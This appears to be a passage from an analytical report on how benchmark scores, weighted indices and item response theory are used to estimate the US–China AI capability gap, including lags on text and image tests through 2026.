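w = s² / (s² + t²)

Here s is the uncertainty in the old estimate, and t is how far the gap on a single test typically lies from the average gap. Both are standard deviations, in points. In the *ResVision* scores, t is about 6.6 points across the six pairs of models.

A well-informed reader might have an s of 2 points. Then w is 4 / (4 + 43.6), or about 0.08, so the reader should move the estimate about 8% of the way. For someone who knows almost nothing about the gap, s might be 10 points and w about 0.70.

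| Reader's starting point | After a 19.5-point US lead (BabyVision) | After a 1.1-point US lead (WorldVQA) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points, fairly sure (s = 2) | 4.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 3 points, very unsure (s = 10) | 14.5 points | 1.7 points |

A single score is most useful to readers who have little other evidence, but it can also mislead them most. A very unsure reader would estimate the US lead at either 14.5 points or 1.7, depending on which test they read about first.

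The value of t comes only from pairs of Chinese models, so it could be different when a Chinese model is compared with a US one. The formula accounts for ordinary differences between tests but not for wrong scores, so a result also deserves less weight if the developer ran the test itself, the questions were public before training, or the models were tested with different image settings.

### One task, several of one kind, or many

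A single task can show that one model is better than another at that task, which is often all a buyer needs to know. A museum that wants to label 50,000 photographs of birds and vases should look at WorldVQA and can ignore BabyVision. A single task can also show that a model is unreliable at that task, as ClockBench did.

Several tests of the same skill make a claim about that skill much more reliable, because they are unlikely to share the same faulty questions or contamination. They add little support for a claim about general capability. In *ResVision*, Kimi K3 leads Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by an average of 19 points on the two naming tests, WorldVQA and SimpleVQA, but Qwen leads by 8 points on the three tests of counting and of whether models are fooled by familiar images. Over all 29 tests, K3 leads by 3.7 points.

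These differences partly cancel out across a broad set of tests. If t is 6.6 points for one test and the tests vary independently, the average of 29 tests has an uncertainty of 6.6 / √29, or about 1.2 points. The actual uncertainty will be larger because similar tests vary together. The average would still be precise enough to distinguish a 4-point lead from no lead, which no single test here could do for general capability.

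But "general" can only mean across the kinds of work the set covers. All 29 of those tests involve understanding still pictures, so even a clear lead on their average would be weak evidence of a lead in operating a computer, and even weaker evidence of a lead in generating video.

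## Combining many tasks into one measure

The best-known combined measures of AI capability include few visual tasks. None of the nine tests in the US government's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro requires images, and only a small part of the Artificial Analysis index and the Epoch Capabilities Index does. All three mainly measure performance on text and code. The same methods could combine tests of images, video and screens, but the choice of tests and weights can determine which country's model ranks first.

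### Averages and weighted indices

A plain average of test scores can mislead when a model has missed one of the tests. In CAISI's table for DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini has scores on only eight of the nine tests, because its run of ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract patterns in grids, had technical problems. GPT-5.4 mini averages 72.8% and DeepSeek 72.1%, but only DeepSeek's average includes ARC-AGI-2. On the eight tests that both took, DeepSeek leads by 75.4% to 72.8%.

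A weighted index multiplies each score by a weight before adding them up. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category counts for a quarter of the total. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka lists the French model Mistral Large 4 at 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories, for a total of 26.0. If knowledge work counted for half and the other categories for a sixth each, its total would be 30.9.

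The way a test's scores are rescaled also affects how much the test counts in an index. Artificial Analysis scores AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, with a chess-style rating. To fit the rating into its index, the company subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. A lead of 100 rating points is therefore worth 5 points on the test and, at a weight of 15%, 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would make the same lead worth 1.5 points on the index.

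Weights are easiest to defend when they match the purpose of the measure. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for different professions, with weights based on how often each kind of task comes up in the field. In the finance and accounting index, for example, multi-step office work gets 30% of the weight and business knowledge gets 25%.

### How grouping tests can reverse a ranking

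An evaluator who gives every category equal weight still has to decide what counts as a category. In December 2025, CAISI published scores on eight tests for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and several US models but did not combine them. The table combines them in three ways for K2 Thinking and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

| | Kimi K2 Thinking | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (two tests) | 45.3 | 56.8 |
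| Software engineering (one test) | 56.2 | 66.7 |
| Science and knowledge (three tests) | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Mathematics (two tests) | 88.7 | 74.5 |
| **Plain average of the eight tests** | 72.6 | 72.8 |
| **Four categories with equal weight** | 68.9 | 70.6 |
| **Three categories, with cybersecurity and software merged** | 74.3 | 72.9 |

The US model leads by 1.7 points with four categories, and the Chinese model leads by 1.4 with three. Either grouping is reasonable, since finding security holes is closely related to programming. OpenAI's GPT-5 was well ahead of both models under all three methods, so the US lead at the frontier was not in doubt.

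Larger leads are harder to reverse by changing the weights. Claude Opus 4.6 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7.7 points when CAISI's five categories count equally. DeepSeek is slightly better at mathematics and science, but those two categories together would need about 90% of the weight to put it ahead. Trying different weights is an easy check on any combined score.

### Item response theory

Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and model ability together, on one scale. Psychologists developed it for exams in which students answer different questions. In its simplest form, the log-odds of success are the model's ability minus the task's difficulty:

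log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model has a 50% chance of succeeding on a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. The formula lets an evaluator compare models that took different tests, if enough of the tests overlap.

Suppose a US model has taken three tests and a Chinese model only two of them.

| | Documents | Video | Screen use | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US model | 88% | 73% | 27% | 62.7% |
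| Chinese model | 82% | 62% | not tested | 72.0% |

The plain average puts the Chinese model 9 points ahead, although it did worse on both tests that it took. Item response theory corrects this in four steps:

1. Convert the scores to log-odds. The US model has about 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, and the Chinese model has 1.5 and 0.5.
2. Choose a zero point, since the scale has none of its own. If the US model's ability is 0, the difficulties are −2.0 for documents, −1.0 for video and 1.0 for screen use.
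3. Find the Chinese model's ability by adding each difficulty to its log-odds. Documents give 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, and video gives 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5.
4. Predict the missing score. The log-odds are −0.5 − 1.0 = −1.5, which is about 18%.

With that prediction filled in, the Chinese model averages 54%, and the US model leads by almost 9 points. In real data, document and video scores would give slightly different estimates of a model's ability, so a program would search for the values that best fit all the scores.

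The prediction assumes that the Chinese model is as far behind on screens as on documents and video. If its developer left out the screen test because the model did badly, the 18% prediction is too favorable to the model. The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends that evaluators with incomplete tables account for the reasons scores are missing.

A common extension also gives each task a slope, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, explains that two models with the same accuracy can then get different ability scores if they fail on different tasks. The resulting ranking could confuse readers who expect ability to follow the percentage correct.

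The method also needs enough models. AI tests have many questions and few models taking them, the reverse of most exams. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated 18,000 conditions based on six AI benchmarks. The statistical tools that could handle large benchmarks sometimes ranked models unreliably when there were few models or their abilities were similar. Leading US and Chinese models are few and close in ability.

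### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index applies item response theory to whole tests instead of single questions. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes a slope for each test:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index draws on 59 tests and covers 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the tests itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developers' own figures for 14 older ones. It adjusts the scores for guessing and for known errors in the answer key, and keeps each model's best result across effort settings. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index.

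Epoch sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to them. A 10-point gap represents the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale, but its effect on scores depends on the test. A model needs about 35 more points on the scale to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, a machine learning test, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

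In August 2026, Epoch AI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 158.6. The 8.9-point gap corresponds to roughly twice the odds of success on WeirdML and 6.5 times the odds on ARC-AGI.

The uncertainty is large compared with most gaps between leading models. DeepSeek's interval ran from 146.9 to 156.9, and GPT-5.5's from 156.4 to 165.9. Epoch now publishes 90% intervals, which are narrower than the 95% intervals CAISI uses.

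A model's score can also change without any new test of that model, because Epoch recalculates all the abilities and difficulties together. In an earlier version of the data, the leading US and Chinese models at the end of 2025 were Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. By August, the leaders for the same date were GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, but the US lead had changed only from 8.7 points to 8.1.

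Recalculating the index may not correct for bias in the underlying scores. Developers may publish only flattering results, and Epoch AI tries to offset this with its own tests and independent leaderboards. It also warns that open-weight models may be more heavily optimised for benchmarks than closed ones. Since many leading Chinese models are open-weight, the index could understate the US lead.

The index grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind funded that paper and helped write it, but Epoch AI's *Overview* states that the index is Epoch's independent product.

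### The US evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine tests in five domains. Two of the tests, PortBench and a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, were not public. PortBench is CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in another language. The table compares DeepSeek's average score in each domain with that of the strongest US model in the evaluation.

| Domain | Tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | US lead in points |
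|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% | 39 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 79% | 33 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified, PortBench | 59% | 79.5% | 20.5 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience, GPQA-Diamond | 82% | 87.5% | 5.5 |
| Mathematics | three competitions | 96.3% | 98.3% | 2 |

The two models have nearly equal scores in mathematics, partly because the tests are close to saturated. On one competition, SMT 2025, DeepSeek scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%, so the US model made a quarter as many mistakes.

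CAISI combined the results using a simple form of item response theory, which treats each task as an exam question. It weighted each domain equally and converted the models' estimated abilities to a chess-style scale, on which a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. The scores were 1,260 ± 28 for GPT-5.5, 999 ± 27 for Opus 4.6, 800 ± 28 for DeepSeek and 749 ± 46 for GPT-5.4 mini.

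The 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task that DeepSeek had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time. The gap looks smaller in the table's percentages because many tasks are so easy or so hard that both models get the same result. If a third of a test's tasks were trivial, a third were impossible, and DeepSeek had an even chance on each of the rest, DeepSeek would score 50% and GPT-5.5 would score 64%.

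To estimate the lag, CAISI used 16 tests to place 35 models on the same scale, then compared the US and Chinese frontiers over time. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own benchmark results had suggested that V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. But according to CFR, a US foreign policy think tank, DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 three to six months behind the frontier.

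CAISI's later estimate for Kimi K3 rests on much less evidence. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and US institutes, placed K3 on a scale of cybersecurity ability using a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. The estimates for the other models used more tests, so K3's interval was wider. K3's estimate covers only cybersecurity, so it is not a general rating and is not comparable with the 800 for DeepSeek.

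### Objections to the eight-month estimate

Florian Brand argued in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) that CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 produce most of the rating gap. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek and estimated the rest, kept PortBench private, and scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

CAISI's figures support the claim that the three disputed tests strongly affect the overall result. These tests are a third of the nine but carry half the weight, because the domains count equally. On the other six, DeepSeek averages 87.8%, behind GPT-5.5 at 91.8% but about level with Opus 4.6, a US model less than three months old at the time, at 87.2%.

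However, leaving them out would remove the hardest tests and both of the private ones, where contamination is least likely. CAISI also states that it committed to its tests in advance rather than choosing them by their results. It scored ARC-AGI-2 the same way for every model, so the unusual method shouldn't favour either country much. The partial run of CTF-Archive-Diamond is a more serious weakness because it is the only test in the cybersecurity domain.

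Brand also objects to the test set-up. CAISI gave models a simple program with a fixed token budget, while developers train their models to work with more capable coding software. A better set-up might raise both countries' scores, but nobody has shown whose would rise more. Lambert, Brand's co-author, also considers the benchmarks imperfect but thinks the closed models are further ahead than Brand believes.

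The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and noted that the Artificial Analysis index showed a steadier gap over time. The suspicion is understandable, because NIST's September 2025 announcement of a CAISI evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted the US commerce secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI has since reported results that favour China, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro being cheaper than a comparable US model on most tests.

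Epoch, which uses different tests and a different formula, also found DeepSeek V4 Pro almost level with GPT-5, scoring them 149.7 and 150. But it gave a higher score, 151.4, to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro. The eight-month lag may therefore describe DeepSeek better than it describes China as a whole, although it is close to Epoch's average lag since 2023, which is seven months.

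### How much of each measure needs vision

| Measure | Tests that need images | Video understanding | Generated images or video |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | none of nine | none | none |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 5.0.1 | picture questions with just under 3% of the weight | none | none |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | four of 59, and parts of two more | none | none |

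CAISI's nine tests use only text, code and grids. The eight-month estimate therefore provides no direct evidence of how well the models handle images, and a model that can't process images could still have ranked first.

Artificial Analysis calls its index "primarily text-based". The clearest visual part is in HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam with a weight of 10%, where 272 of the 1,000 questions have images. Page images may also help with GDP.pdf, a long-document test with a weight of 5%, but every model also gets the full extracted text. In AA-Briefcase, models with vision can open image files, though the methodology doesn't show how many tasks require this. The index does not include MMMU-Pro, the exam-style picture test.

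Text-only models receive the 272 picture questions without the pictures, and wrong answers count against them. A text-only model loses about 1.4 index points if it gets none of these questions right but would have got half right with vision. The index can therefore penalise a model for lacking vision, but it hardly distinguishes good vision from mediocre vision.

Epoch's four clearly visual tests are VPCT (predicting where a falling ball will land), GeoBench (identifying where a photo was taken), and two versions of the desktop test OSWorld. ScienceQA and Humanity's Last Exam also include some picture questions. But a model needs only four scores to enter the index, and none has to come from a visual test, so two models can have the same Epoch score even if one was never given a visual test.

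Visual and text skills probably tend to improve together, so these measures still provide some evidence about multimodal models. That evidence is weak, though, because the measures could easily miss a country that had fallen behind on images alone.

### A combined measure for multimodal tasks

A multimodal measure could report separate scores for understanding, screen use and generation, because different models and companies often lead in each. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* already reports separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. Epoch AI requires at least two tests in each domain. Its four visual tests would meet that requirement but are too narrow to represent image understanding.

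The understanding score would cover exam questions, charts, documents, video, basic visual skills and naming. Evaluators would choose the task groups and their weights before seeing any results, and would drop questions that models can answer without the image. If many models had taken overlapping tests, evaluators could combine the results using item response theory. Otherwise, they could use a weighted average of shared tests.

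Published scores from early 2026 show how sensitive a combined score would be. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro with Kimi K2.5 on nine tests. It leaves out InfoVQA, where Gemini's score was suspiciously low.

| Group | Tests | Average US lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Video-MME, Video-MMMU, MotionBench, LongVideoBench, LVBench | −0.5 |
| Documents | OmniDocBench, OCRBench | −1.2 |
| Basic visual skills | BabyVision | 13.2 |
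| Naming | WorldVQA | 1.1 |

The US leads by 3.2 points if the four groups are weighted equally, and by 1.0 if the nine tests are. Without BabyVision, China leads by 0.5. An evaluator should publish all three results, since a reader who saw only one would be far too confident about which country is ahead.

For screen use, the score would be the share of tasks completed on desktops, websites and phones. To address Brand's objection to simple set-ups, evaluators could run every model twice, once with a common program and once with the software its developer recommends.

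Measuring generation would require ratings from human votes, with separate ratings for images, editing and video. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that its index leaves out rating-based tests because the index needs scores between 0 and 1.

Merging the three scores into one would require deciding how many percentage points on a screen test equal one rating point for video, and no data can determine that. Lambert (2026) objected in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap as a single distance hides which capabilities the models have. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) reviewed 56 sources on measuring AI progress and found no single number that could replace the rest. Costa recommended a set of measures, each with a stated role, and cited CAISI's combination of item response theory, fixed test conditions and cost figures as a good example.

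To keep the scale consistent when replacing a saturated test, evaluators would also have to run a group of models on both the old test and the new one. Costa estimated that reliably detecting a 10% stretch in the scale would take about 23 to 31 shared models in the two cases the paper examined. Few pairs of multimodal tests share that many models. A developer who wants a model included in such a measure could help by running it on last year's tests as well as this year's.

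## How the gap has changed over time

On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models lagged US models by an average of about five months in 2025 and six in the first eight months of 2026. On image exams, the US lead fell from 13.5 points at the end of 2023 to about 2.5 in September 2026, but mostly because gaps shrink as scores approach 100%. Reports on the 2026 trend disagree mainly because they use different tests, units and Chinese models.

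### How to compute a lag

To find how far China is behind on a given date:

1. Find the highest score that any released Chinese model had reached by that date.
2. Find the first US model with a higher score.
3. Count the months from that US model's release to the chosen date.

In the table Epoch AI published with its comparison of the two countries, the best Chinese score on 11 December 2025 was 145.28, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3, released 239 days earlier on 16 April, scored 146.76, so the lag was about 7.9 months. OpenAI's o4-mini, released the same day as o3, fell just short of Qwen3-Max with 144.92.

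OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, almost four months before people could use it. Counting from the announcement makes the lag 11.7 months. The release date is the better choice because the national frontier includes only released models, and comparing one country's announcement dates with the other's release dates would exaggerate the lag.

The lag also depends on the end date. China reached o3's level in only 5.3 months, when Alibaba released Qwen3-Max on 24 September 2025. The lag then grew by 2.6 months during the wait for a better Chinese model, reaching 7.9 months on 11 December.

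A small error in a score can cause a large error in the estimated lag. Epoch's interval for Qwen3-Max is 139.8 to 153.2. If the true score were at the top of that range, the first US model to beat it would be Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would be less than a month. If the score were at the bottom, the lag would be about a year. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had almost the same score, 145.05, with a much narrower interval, which makes a lag of five to nine months more likely.

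Two models rarely have the same score, so an evaluator also has to decide how to measure the gap when a Chinese model scores between two US models. scaling01 estimated a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3, depending on whether it was counted from the stronger or the weaker US model. Fitting a straight line to each country's frontier and measuring the distance between the lines gave 6.1 months.

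The blogger also forecast how long China would take to reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April 2026. The estimate was about 11 months based on the trend for all Chinese models, or just under nine based on Moonshot's or Zhipu's own trend. These forecasts depend on past rates of progress continuing.

### Lags since 2023

Epoch AI calculated the lag for every day since 2023 on which both countries had a score, and found an average of seven months. It treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. The longest lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. GPT-4 was unusual because it led the index for about a year. According to Epoch AI, no model since has led for much more than three months.

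The one-point tolerance can change the measured lag considerably. In scores that Epoch AI updated on 1 September 2026, the best Chinese model as of 11 December 2025 was DeepSeek-V3.2, at 146.47. The first US model to beat it was still o3, at 147.06, so the lag without the tolerance was still 7.9 months. With the tolerance, o3's 0.59-point lead counts as a tie. The first US model more than a point ahead was o3-pro, released in June 2025, which reduces the lag to 6.0 months.

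The measured lag of open-weight models behind closed ones depends on a similar choice. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026 when an open model counted as caught up once its score wasn't significantly lower than the closed model's. The average rose to six months when the open model had to score strictly higher.

The table gives the time from the release of a leading US model to the release of the first Chinese model to score at least as high. It uses the September 2026 scores without any tolerance.

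| US model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 18.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 6.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking, July 2025 | 7.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
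| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | none by 1 September 2026 | more than 5.9 |

Chinese models took longer to match GPT-4 in this analysis than in Epoch's original one, partly because the scores have changed and partly because near matches don't count here. Qwen2-72B came within a point of GPT-4's score in June 2024, 14.8 months after GPT-4's release.

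Leaving out US models that China has not yet matched would make China look as if it were catching up faster than it was, because a recent model can only have a finished lag if China matched it quickly. Among matched models, the lag falls steadily from 9.4 months for o3 to 5.3 months for GPT-5.3 Codex. But GPT-5.4 Pro was still unmatched on 1 September, after more than 5.3 months. In December 2025, leaving out unmatched models would have excluded o3, which took longer to match than any other model in the table except GPT-4.

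Epoch's daily method avoids this problem because the lag keeps growing until a better Chinese model appears. Applying it to the September 2026 scores, again without the tolerance, gives an average lag of 4.9 months in 2025 and 6.3 months from January to August 2026. The 2025 average is low mainly because of DeepSeek-R1, which was only about a month behind o1 when it came out in January 2025. The lag then grew to seven months before another Chinese model reduced it.

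### The record on images

Chinese models caught up more slowly on images than on text in 2024. Stanford HAI's AI Index 2025 compared the best US and Chinese scores at the end of 2023 and 2024. The US lead on MMLU, a text exam covering dozens of subjects, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3. On MMMU, a university-level exam with images, it fell only from 13.5 to 8.1.

One likely reason is that some of the strongest Chinese text models, such as DeepSeek-V3, couldn't process images.

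The closest match for MMMU in 2026 is Vals AI's four-option version of MMMU-Pro. It is somewhat harder than MMMU, so the last row below isn't perfectly comparable with the first two.

| Date | Best US score | Best Chinese score | US lead in points | US lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 59.4% | 45.9% | 13.5 | 0.54 |
| End of 2024 | 78.2% | 70.1% | 8.1 | 0.43 |
| September 2026 | 90.6% | 88.2% | 2.5 | 0.26 |

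The US lead fell by about four-fifths in percentage points but only by half in log-odds. If the log-odds lead had stayed at 0.54, the best Chinese model would have scored about 85% in September 2026, and the US would have led by 5.8 points. So about 7.7 points of the 11-point drop come from both countries' scores rising towards 100%, and the other 3.3 come from China catching up.

Even the smaller improvement is uncertain. The leads in the first two rows are based on 900 questions, so each has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points.

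The series can't yet extend to December because Moonshot hasn't published an MMMU-Pro score for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The US lead may have changed since September.

### Lags on visual tests

The lag calculation also works on a single test. On Video-MMMU, a set of questions about recorded lectures, Kimi K2.5 scored 86.6% when Moonshot released it on 27 January 2026. GPT-5 had scored only 84.6%. Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, was the first US model to exceed Kimi K2.5's score, with 87.6%. The lag was 70 days, or 2.3 months.

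That result is very imprecise. Video-MMMU has 900 questions, so Kimi K2.5's score has a margin of error of about 2.2 points. If its true accuracy were 84.4%, GPT-5 would have been the first US model to pass it, and the lag would be 5.7 months. If it were 88.8%, Kimi would be ahead of Gemini and there would be no lag.

Kimi K3 lagged US models by at least 4.8 months on Vals AI's version of MMMU-Pro. It scored about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, about five months before K3. The lag would be longer if an older US model had also reached 88.2%.

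On BabyVision, the test of basic visual skills, a Chinese model matched Gemini 3 Pro's 49.7% at most 7.9 months later. Kimi K3 scored 55.1% in July 2026, but a less well-known Chinese model could have passed Gemini earlier. This estimate of the lag is also rough, because different teams ran the two models and image settings have a large effect on scores.

These three lags are in the same range as those on Epoch's index, which mostly covers text. They don't suggest that China is years behind on images, but three tests with different models can't establish a trend.

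In video generation, the lag can reverse. ByteDance led Google by 85 rating points in May 2026, which put the US behind China at that time.

### Why point gaps shrink near the top

A lead of 95% to 90% is half as large in percentage points as a lead of 60% to 50%, but it is larger in log-odds (0.75 versus 0.41).

The gap in points can change a lot while the lag in time stays the same. Suppose both countries' best models improve by 1.5 in log-odds per year on a hypothetical picture test, and China is always eight months behind.

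| Year | US score | Chinese score | US lead in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 7.6% | 10.6 | 8 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 8 |
| 3 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 19.6 | 8 |
| 4 | 95.3% | 88.1% | 7.2 | 8 |
| 5 | 98.9% | 97.1% | 1.8 | 8 |

China would appear to be falling behind based on years 1 and 2 alone, but to have almost caught up based on years 3 to 5.

The ceiling on benchmark scores doesn't explain every narrowing gap. At the end of 2024, the best MMLU scores were around 90%, where a 0.3-point lead means only about 3% fewer mistakes. Chinese models had caught up on that test, although contamination could have helped them.

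### New tests and uneven releases

Evaluators replace tests once the leading models score too high on them, so a long series may mix figures with different units. The Next Web (2026) reported that the US lead had fallen to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023. The older figures are differences in accuracy on fixed tests, while the 2.7% is a percentage of an Arena rating, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. The older range also leaves out the smaller 13.5-point lead on MMMU, the only image test in the original comparison.

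The measured lag can also change when the tests change. In May 2026, CAISI matched DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched Zhipu's newest model with GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier.

The measured lag was two months shorter in July than in May, probably in part because the set of tests changed. The July set left out ARC-AGI-2, which had a fifth of the weight in May and was one of DeepSeek's weakest tests. On the eight tests that both Chinese models took, GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by an average of only 1.5 points. Such a small difference seems unlikely to represent four months of US progress, the time between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

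Uneven release dates make the measured lag jump even when the tests stay the same. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model on Epoch's index was Qwen3.7-Max, and the lag was 7.1 months. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the next day, and the lag fell to 4.4 months, so two correct estimates published a day apart could have differed by almost three months. By 1 September the lag had risen to 5.9 months because no Chinese company had released a better model.

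Fitting a line to each country's frontier, as scaling01 did, reduces these jumps, but a fitted line takes longer to reflect a real change in the rate of progress. Averaging the lag over several months is simpler and has the same drawback.

### Why reports disagree about 2026

Reports published in 2026 described the US lead as widening, steady or narrowing. They relied on three different sets of data.

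| Source of the data | Period | Unit | Reported trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests of text, code and grids | up to April | chess-style rating points | widening |
| Artificial Analysis index | up to spring | index points | steady |
| LiveBench, in Bloomberg Intelligence's analysis | early 2026 to September | percentage of the score | narrowing |

The claim that the US government found a widening gap comes from The Decoder's reading of a chart in the May report. The chart has a fitted line for each country. In the text, CAISI says that the US tends to lead by roughly eight months, but doesn't mention a widening gap.

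If US models start to improve faster, the gap in scores can widen even when the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year before that. An eight-month lag equals a gap of 4 points at the old rate and more than 9 at the new one.

The two measures can even move in opposite directions, as they did on Epoch's index in 2026.

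| Date | US lead in index points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 31 December 2024 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| 31 December 2025 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| 30 April 2026 | 10.7 | 5.4 |
| 1 September 2026 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

Between December and April, the US lead grew by 2 points, while Chinese models' lag in time fell by three months. The lag fell because Chinese models had passed GPT-5, but the lead grew because OpenAI had released much stronger models. From April to September, the lead halved and the lag grew slightly.

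The choice of Chinese model also affected the May estimate. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 8.5 months behind when it came out on 24 April, which is close to CAISI's figure. Kimi K2.6 was 5.2 months behind on the same day, so a trend line that ended with Kimi would have shown a smaller US lead.

The Decoder contrasted CAISI's chart with the Artificial Analysis index, where it found a fairly steady gap. But two months later, in July, the blogger scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's. If the trends continued, scaling01 calculated, Chinese models would overtake US ones in late 2027. The blogger doubted this forecast because agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index and may be easier to train for.

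By late November, the gap on the Artificial Analysis index was 18 points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the added tests. US companies had also released stronger models. Without scores for both periods on one version of the index, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from each cause.

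The evidence that the gap is narrowing comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm. It put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%, but this figure is also from Bloomberg Intelligence, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

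Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* bases its figure on LiveBench, a set of text tests, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model scored 83.4. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the US score. The Anthropic model also lost about 12% fewer points than DeepSeek's, which makes its lead sound larger.

China Daily mentions the AI Index's 2.7% in the same article. The similarity between the two percentages is a coincidence and doesn't show that independent sources agree, because one is a share of a test score and the other is a share of a chess-style rating.

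Still, the narrowing on LiveBench is too large to be only a ceiling effect. If the best US model scored between 70% and 83% when the gap was 15%, its lead in log-odds was at least 0.46. By September, the lead had fallen to 0.16. Chinese models improved faster than US ones on this test, though LiveBench is public and developers can train for its types of questions.

Evidence from cybersecurity also points to a narrower gap by the summer. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found recent Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute found that GLM-5.2 most closely matched Claude Opus 4.6, and CAISI reached the same conclusion with its own cybersecurity tests.

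The most plausible account is that the lag shrank from a peak of more than nine months in January 2026 to about five or six months by late summer. It is less clear whether it has grown since then. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but those may not be either country's best models. The article also includes a forecast that tighter chip rules and measures against copying US models might widen the lag to as much as nine months.

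Much of the argument about whether China is catching up concerns changes of two or three months. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models months behind, even as commentators kept saying China was closing in. Epoch's scores also put them months behind, except in the few weeks after DeepSeek-R1. The 2026 dispute has little bearing on image capabilities, because all three datasets behind it are mostly text.
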